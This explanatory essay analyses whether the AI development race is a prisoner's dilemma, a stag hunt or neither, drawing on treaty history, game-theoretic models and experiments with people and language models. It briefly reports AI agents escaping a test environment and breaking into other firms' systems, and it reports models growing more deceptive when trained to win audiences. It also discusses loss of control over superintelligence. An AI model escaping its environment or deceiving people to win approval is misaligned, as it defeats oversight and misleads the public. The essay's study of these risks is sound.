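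A treaty ended the race to sell chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. The treaty changed the payoffs by barring members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, so countries that refused to join lost markets. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' extra costs. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made compliance cheaper.

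The United States may never have been in a trap over CFCs. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the country of cutting them would be dozens of times the costs, even if no other country made cuts. Having such a large country willing to move first made the rest of the agreement easier to reach. Violations were also hard to hide. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

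Arms control depends more on inspection, because a hidden missile leaves no trace in the atmosphere. To see roughly what inspection does, suppose the payoffs in the varnish table are yearly and two countries have agreed to disarm. Each gets 2 a year if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3 a year until the other finds out, and then both rearm and get 1 a year.

Over ten years, an honest country makes 20. A country that cheats makes 3 + 9 = 12 if its rival finds out after one year, and 18 + 4 = 22 if it stays hidden for six. Cheating earns more than honesty only if it stays hidden for more than five years, so inspectors who would notice within a year or two remove the temptation, even if they can't punish anyone. The temptation returns near the end of a fixed period, when the rival has little time left to respond.

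The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. The end of inspections made the dispute harder to settle, though it may not have caused it.

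The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret germ weapons programme. The United States had given up germ weapons on its own in 1969, but the treaty gave it no way to check whether the Soviet Union had done the same.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Effect on an individual mistake | Effect on a trap | Common weakness |
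|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Often enough | Little, unless it reaches someone who can change the payoffs | People may ignore it |
| Testing before use | Reveals side effects early | Rivals drop it if it is voluntary and costly | Misses unusual uses |
| Liability | Gives the actor a reason to look for harm | Works if each actor pays for its own share | Someone has to trace the harm |
| Binding rule with verification | Usually more than the case needs | Can make restraint the best choice | Actors switch to something the rule leaves out |
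| Side payments | Not needed | Win over actors who would lose by an agreement | Somebody has to pay |
| Fewer competitors | Does not supply missing knowledge | Each actor bears more of its own damage | Survivors may overcharge |

Leaded petrol shows how much information can achieve when a country gains by stopping alone. Lead harms the children of the country that burns it, so no government needs to wait for its neighbours to stop. No treaty forced countries to give up leaded petrol, but in 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme began working with companies and campaigners to persuade the more than one hundred countries still using it to stop. The last, Algeria, stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

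On the lake, an owner who turns off the filter gains $299 a month, so a rule against it works only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $299. If inspectors visit half of the farms each month, a $600 fine is just enough. If they visit one in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,990, about three times what a farm can earn in a good month, and a bankrupt owner might never pay it. Better inspection can therefore deter owners more effectively than a larger fine.

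When rivals differ, a side payment can persuade the keener one to accept restraint. In the earlier contest, the keener rival refused a coin toss because it could expect 169 from competing and only 150 from the toss. The other could expect 6 from competing and 50 from the toss. If the less keen rival paid the keener one any amount between 19 and 44 to accept the toss, both would be better off than if they competed. With a payment of 30, for example, the less keen rival could expect 20 and the keener one 180. The Montreal fund worked on the same principle, with rich countries paying for restraint that they valued more than poorer ones did.

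Under a programme called Spare the Air, officials in the San Francisco Bay Area ask people to leave their cars at home on smoggy days. Each driver who complies gives up a convenient trip and breathes almost the same air as before. Bowman Cutter and Matthew Neidell (2009) found that the appeals reduced traffic by only about 3%. Drivers already knew about the smog, and the appeals didn't change their reasons for driving.

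In 1989, Mexico City began banning most cars from the roads on one weekday each week, according to the last digit of the number plate. A binding rule was the right type of remedy for a trap, but the officials had overlooked a side effect. Lucas Davis (2008) found no improvement in the air and evidence that people had bought additional cars, many of them old and dirty, so that they could drive every day. The drivers were still in a trap, but the city had made an individual mistake, which it could correct without the cooperation of other cities.

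## Is the AI race a trap of this kind?

Companies and governments are competing to build more capable AI systems, and many people inside the companies say that everyone would be safer if development were slower. This could be a trap, a mistake, or a risk that competitors accept because they expect to profit from it. Which it is depends on how likely fast development is to cause a disaster, how much the developers would lose in one, and what they believe about both.

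### One prize, three games

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. They split it evenly if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing can also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing, whichever firm caused it. This is a common risk, unlike a private risk, which would strike only the firm that took it. The probability of disaster is p if one firm races, q if both do, and zero if neither does.

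If both firms hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it can expect 90(1 − p) and its rival 10(1 − p). If both race, each can expect 50(1 − q).

| Risk of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.4 | 50 | 72 | 30 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 15 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 5 | Restraint is dominant |

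At the lowest risk, racing is the dominant choice, because a firm can expect 72 instead of 50 if its rival holds back and 30 instead of 8 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race, and each can expect 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both held back.

When p is 0.5 and q is 0.7, a firm no longer benefits from racing alone, but it still does better to race if its rival does. When q rises to 0.95, a firm does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so the firms don't need an agreement.

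Suppose both firms believe that q is 0.4 and p is 0.2, when the true figures are 0.95 and 0.5. Both race because each expects a payoff of 30, but the true expected payoff is 2.5. This is an individual mistake, and either firm would stop on its own if it saw convincing evidence. If the true q is instead 0.7, they are in a stag hunt, and the evidence would help only if each firm believed that the other had accepted it too.

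The table counts a disaster only as losing the prize, with a payoff of 0. The people who run the firms would presumably consider a disaster that killed them much worse. If a disaster counted as −310 instead, racing against a firm that holds back would stop being the better choice once p passed 10%, rather than 44%. Two developers who agree on the odds can therefore still face different games if they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

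*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But most of those researchers do not decide how fast a company develops AI.

### Does a second racer add to the danger?

If each firm that races has a separate chance p of causing the disaster, the probability that neither of two racing firms causes it is (1 − p)². Racing is the dominant strategy when p is below 44%, and restraint is dominant when p is above 80%. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt.

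But suppose the same hidden flaw would ruin any project, so that q equals p. Then a firm that holds back while its rival races gives up 40 points of the prize without making anyone safer. As long as the risk is below 100 percent, a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds the same split in a game about AI systems that design better AI systems, which do the same in turn. Two players each decide whether to start this process. Starting it is worth 1 to the player who starts it and causes expected damage of r to both players. If the damage adds up and both players start, each gets 1 − 2r. At r = 1/4, both gain. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, starting does a player more harm than good, so neither should start, whatever the other does.

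If the damage is not additive, each player gets 1 − r when both start. Both gain if r is below 1, and they are in a stag hunt if r is above 1. No value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies somewhere between these extremes.

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, a candle in either flat will burn down the whole building. Neither tenant would take the risk living alone, but one whose neighbour lights candles anyway might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that both would end up lighting candles when they could sit safely under electric light, and his best explanation is habit. Perhaps they always used tiny, harmless candles, and one day the shops had only huge ones. Similarly, AI developers got used to pushing ahead when the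 systems were much weaker.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a higher risk of catastrophe does nothing to deter a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). In its model, a catastrophe harms everyone equally, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares its options. This makes sense for a firm choosing between first and second place in a race that will happen anyway, but less sense for a firm whose restraint might prevent the race, because that firm is comparing a world with the risk to one without it.

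### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

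A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other number, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

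s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Extra teams make things worse because a team pays for its own recklessness only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. This is a trap. With two teams, each could expect 0.5 if both were fully safe, and each ends up with 0.25.

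If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable one wins, but the size of its lead, ∆, limits how careful it can be. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up could win by dropping its own safety just below s − ∆, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s is no higher than ∆/e, so ∆/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster.

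Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know only their own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest here when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a weak team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to cut corners, and neither does a leader who can't see a rival close behind.

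Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When both skill and enmity matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

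The finding about information also depends on the teams choosing their safety levels only once. They can learn that a rival is close, but they can't make slowing down conditional on the rival doing the same.

### Firms that can watch and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

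Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total progress it has made so far. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, below full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk stays level or grows with the distance above the threshold. If the firms pause after that point, existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

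With capabilities A for the firm and B for its rival, a firm earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Pacing generally means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two tied firms that pace move along the threshold at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and wait.

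When two firms race together, their profits grow at rate α − β. When they pace, profits grow at only g times that rate. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth, and this is the model's lower cutoff. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below it, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. (For risks that change during the race, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equivalent constant risk.)

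The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth that a firm adds by racing when it takes its rival's speed as given. If the risk is above this cutoff, even a leader whose rival never slows down does better by spending some time at the threshold, because the frontier is safe while its lead lasts.

Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, count time in years, and suppose the risk is the same everywhere above the threshold.

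| Disaster risk (rate per year) | What can be an equilibrium | What earns both firms more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Pacing |

A disaster rate of 0.5 a year means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year. Two firms would accept that risk because profits in this example grow so fast, multiplying by about 2.7 a year when both race and by about 1.6 when both pace.

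Below the lower cutoff, both firms are better off racing, so they are not in a trap, even if racing harms the public. In the middle range, they have the same problem as players in a stag hunt. When the equivalent risk is 0.9, two tied firms would each earn 0.400 per unit of current profit if both paced and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does worse by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh work out a case in which a slightly more capable firm would earn 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by waiting at the threshold until its rival caught up and then racing. The firm therefore races, although waiting would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%.

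Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, a pause would mean years of lost growth while the danger remained, and the firms may prefer to race even though they would have paced from a starting point closer to the threshold.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. With a constant risk of 0.15 a year, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.5. At g = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. At g = 0.95 the risk is above both cutoffs, and only pacing is an equilibrium. Quicker safety work does make racing less dangerous, but in this model a larger effect is that firms gain less by going faster than safety does. If the risk instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety moves at almost full speed, because racing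 firms stay close to the threshold, where the risk is low.

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability as it develops. In another version, a new system stays hidden inside the firm until its release, after a fixed lag. A firm can then promise to pace, race in secret, and build a lead that its rival discovers too late to undo. In the example above, with a constant risk of 0.9, both firms can keep pacing if the lag is less than about seven months. With a risk of 0.6, the lag has to be less than about one month. If it is longer, each firm gains by racing in secret although both would prefer to pace, which is again very like a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is above the upper cutoff, both firms can keep pacing whatever the lag.

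Information therefore reduces the danger here, whereas it usually increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and the prospect of that response deters them from speeding up, much as inspection can deter two disarmed countries from rearming. Their model suggests that firms would benefit from letting outside evaluators track unreleased systems. Knowing how close the race is helps only if firms can respond other than by cutting corners.

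Some of the assumptions favour restraint. Both firms know where the safety threshold is and how the risk grows above it, which no AI company knows today. There are only two firms, and neither can win a prize that ends the contest. Other assumptions work against restraint. The firms ignore everyone else's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of those losses would find it easier to pace. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither can raise it by funding safety research. In the version with hidden systems, only released systems are dangerous, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

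### Which game do people think they are in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company or country that slowed down alone could lose commercially or strategically. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition for an international framework to slow development if necessary. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from stopping alone. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, also writes of a commercial race to the bottom in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

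But a company that would lose out by stopping alone could just as easily be in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would still speed up once its rivals really had slowed down, and in that case only an enforced agreement would help.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) and Young (2025) see competition between states as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues have tried to work out when this description applies. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. The harm from losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

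Their formulas give these results for one level of uncertainty about the technology, assuming the loser gets nothing. If the states are evenly matched, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the other races to catch up when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, both pause.

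Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. This is weak evidence for a particular value of C, because a government can found an institute without being willing to give up a lead. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

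Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that the competition to build AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, a country can pull ahead and win. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself may win this race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares AI developers to cities that each rush to bring in a wooden horse before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and if they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by bringing one in first.

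If that is right, restraint may not require a treaty. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives the example of people all over the world coordinating not to eat sand, which only requires them to understand that eating it is bad for them. Even if dangerous AI would benefit the people who build it, perhaps because the harms would come much later, she is more hopeful than most, because societies have held back other valuable technologies. Many countries have not pursued human cloning, for example, despite having no explicit agreement against it, although she thinks it could have made them more competitive.

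Grace's argument is more persuasive about what developers should do than about what they will do. It fits the case with a 95% risk, where restraint is the dominant strategy. The sand example works because almost everyone already agrees about sand, but a developer who puts the risk from AI at 5% will not think the argument describes their situation.

Another objection to the race metaphor, made in an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, is that most readers take it to imply a finish line. The article accepts that the United States benefits from being ahead in AI, but only at the margin, and says this does not justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies get. A smaller advantage changes the result of the worked example. Suppose a firm that races alone gets 60 instead of 90, and its rival gets 40. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.4, racing alone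 is now worth 48, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worth 32, more than the 30 from racing together. Each firm now does better by holding back whatever its rival does, even though the same risks produced a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage was larger.

### If the risk is small

The worked example leaves out a possible benefit of racing. Greater speed might increase the prize, for instance by bringing new medicines sooner. If the prize grows from 100 to 120 when both firms race, each can expect 60(1 − q), which is more than 50 as long as q is below about 17%. Anyone who thinks the danger is smaller than that can reasonably see the race as ordinary competition.

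*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player laboratory game. If we ignore the game's risk of final ruin, players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each per round, and players who both play safe get 1 each, a pattern game theorists call Deadlock. Over a whole race, the unsafe pair would make 68 each and the safe pair 59. The safe pair does better once each unsafe player's risk of losing everything exceeds 13%.

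A race can benefit the competitors and still be bad for everyone else. In the example with the larger prize, a 10% risk leaves each firm with an expected payoff of 54, so both prefer to race. The public faces the same disaster and may get little of the prize. The firms are like the factory that pollutes a town, and an agreement between them would not help because neither wants one.

In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies can regulate themselves, which suggests he thinks the risk is manageable. He also said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run paper *Global Times*.

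People disagree about risk partly because they imagine different disasters. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One suggestion was to fix weaknesses in computer security first, and another was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Some participants seemed to expect a stronger version of today's AI, and others expected systems that run their own factories or think in ways nobody can follow. With such different expectations, they would probably have struggled to agree on a value for r.

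### If falling behind is worse

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On this view, a state that falls behind suffers more than commercial losses.

Suppose a state that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 10. Even with p at 0.5 and q at 0.95, it now does better to race if its rival races, because it gets 2.5 rather than 0. If the rival holds back, it still does better to hold back too, because it gets 50 rather than 45. The lower payoff for falling behind has turned a game in which both states would hold back into a stag hunt. Bessent's conclusion therefore depends on his prediction that China would not pause even if the United States did.

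The game changes again if each state hopes to dominate the other. If racing while the other held back were worth 120 to a state that avoided disaster, its expected payoff would be 60, more than it gets from mutual restraint. Each state would then do better by racing whatever the other did, so both would race, with a 95% chance of disaster. Some American statements suggest hopes of this kind. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first.

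Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and reply that by racing, the United States risks losing the race, starting a war, or losing control of what it builds. They also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, predictions that China will race are doubtful, but the United States could make them come true by racing itself. The paper acknowledges, however, that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could easily misjudge what the other is doing.

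Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes how much the United States would lose by slowing down. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research because more computing power lets a country run more experiments and put more AI systems to work. Even if China pooled its computing power or American export controls failed, Parrack thinks the United States could probably slow down without losing too much.

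In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances.

Chinese experts quoted in Qi's article regard both the American calls to slow down and the refusals to do so as ways of containing China. An official newspaper has obvious reasons to print this view. But if the Chinese government believes it too, an American offer to slow down would do little to persuade Chinese leaders that the United States would settle for an equal pace.

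## Do people and AI models race when tested?

Whether a rival would match an offer to slow down is partly a question about behaviour, but formal models mostly assume the answer. A few researchers have tested people and AI models in small races. People took the risky option more than half the time, and were more likely to take it just after their rival had. AI models ranged from very cautious to almost always reckless. But none of the four main studies compares the same choice with and without a rival, so they are weaker evidence about competition than their titles suggest.

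### A race between two people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person online. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

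Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Mutual restraint earns players more than mutual racing only above 13%, so there is no trap at the 10% level. At the higher levels, restraint earns far more. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe make 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 each at the 60% level and 7 at the 90% level.

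Even so, restraint is fragile, because a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. At the 90% level, a player who makes one such choice in nine rounds runs a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. On average they chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% level and 56% of the time at the 60% and 90% levels. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% level later. At the 90% level, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

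Before the race, each participant also picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. Other things being equal, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45% of the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

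The evidence on players' position in the race is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

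Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that people took risks because they feared falling behind. The rules offer a simpler explanation. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so even without fear, someone who was two steps behind and did not expect to catch up had good reason to choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points a round at almost no risk.

The findings about the rival's move and the player's position also come from analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. They warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history of the race. Pairing people with a computer that moves at random would better test whether one player's risk-taking provokes another's.

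### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models (AI systems that read and write text) the same game, including the 1.0 or 1.5 steps a round and the 20% chance of ending after the fifth. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers recorded 60 players per model.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe only 17% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human rate of 56%. Google's three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, at 73% to 83%.

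The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices for the human players and the five models with published figures at each risk level.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
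| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time at the 10% level and almost never at the 90% level. Its average of 33% Unsafe implies that it mostly played Safe at the 60% level too. At each level, its choices mostly matched whichever of the two simplest policies, always Safe or always Unsafe, leaves both players better off. But Opus was playing against a copy of itself, so the result doesn't show what it would do against a Gemini model that kept choosing Unsafe.

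A model could match the human average without behaving like a person. Pham and colleagues grouped players by their moves in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict each player's next move from five clues. The rival's previous move was by far the most useful clue for people, and also the most useful for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5.4-nano it was the least useful, which suggests that the model wasn't really racing its rival, even though it chose Unsafe nearly as often as people did.

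The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time, well above its rate in two-player races. The extra rivals may not be the reason, because the payoffs changed too. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race and a third of a point in a three-player race, but loses 0.2 points in a five-player race. The larger races also had longer instructions, and the researchers ran only ten for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

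With no personality assigned, GPT-5-nano's choices were consistent with the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. In the larger races, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described the company's boss as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for players in last place. Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who are more inclined to take risks tend to become leaders. This affects any comparison between leaders and players who are behind, including the comparison among human players.

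Changing the description of the boss from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator's instructions can therefore affect a model's choices far more than the state of the race does.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The researchers did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may well do better. Still, a model that loses track of who is ahead can make moves that look like a strategy.

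### A setback that spares the loser

In both experiments the risk is private, because one player's setback doesn't change the rival's points. But the disaster people fear from advanced AI is a shared risk, as it is in most formal models of the AI race.

In the game, a player can avoid the risk of a setback by finishing second. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe after that will finish half a step behind, earning 0.6 points in the first round and 2 in each of the other eight. The player is certain to keep those 16.6 points, whereas matching the rival and tying would yield an expected 6.8. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser, the 16.6 points would be worth only about 1.7 on average. Letting a rival win likewise does not protect an AI developer from a disaster that affects everyone.

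A common risk also changes who loses when a gamble fails. In the experiments, winners who took risks bore the whole loss from a setback. If the setback struck everyone, the rival and outsiders would bear part of the loss, and a selfish player would have no reason to consider their share. But the public-goods experiments found that people are not wholly selfish, so some might take fewer risks to spare others. A common risk could therefore lead to more or fewer Unsafe choices than a private one, and we cannot tell which from either experiment.

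The games are therefore a better guide to dangers that fall mainly on the company that takes them, such as a rushed product that fails and ruins its maker. The 56% figure is not an estimate of how often AI developers would risk everyone's safety.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the paper whose title puzzled Mark Liberman, tested models in a setting closer to ordinary commerce. El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by another language model, each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's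 comments.

Another AI model then checked the texts for deception. For sales pitches it looked for misrepresentation of the product. For election statements and social media posts it looked for figures that were not in the source material, which the paper calls disinformation. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
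|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay faithful to the facts. The increases were mostly small in absolute terms. For example, the widely quoted 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Success and deception didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures.

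Two of the three comparisons in the paper's abstract also combine results from different training runs; only the social media comparison uses figures from the same run. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method, under which deception rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from training with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

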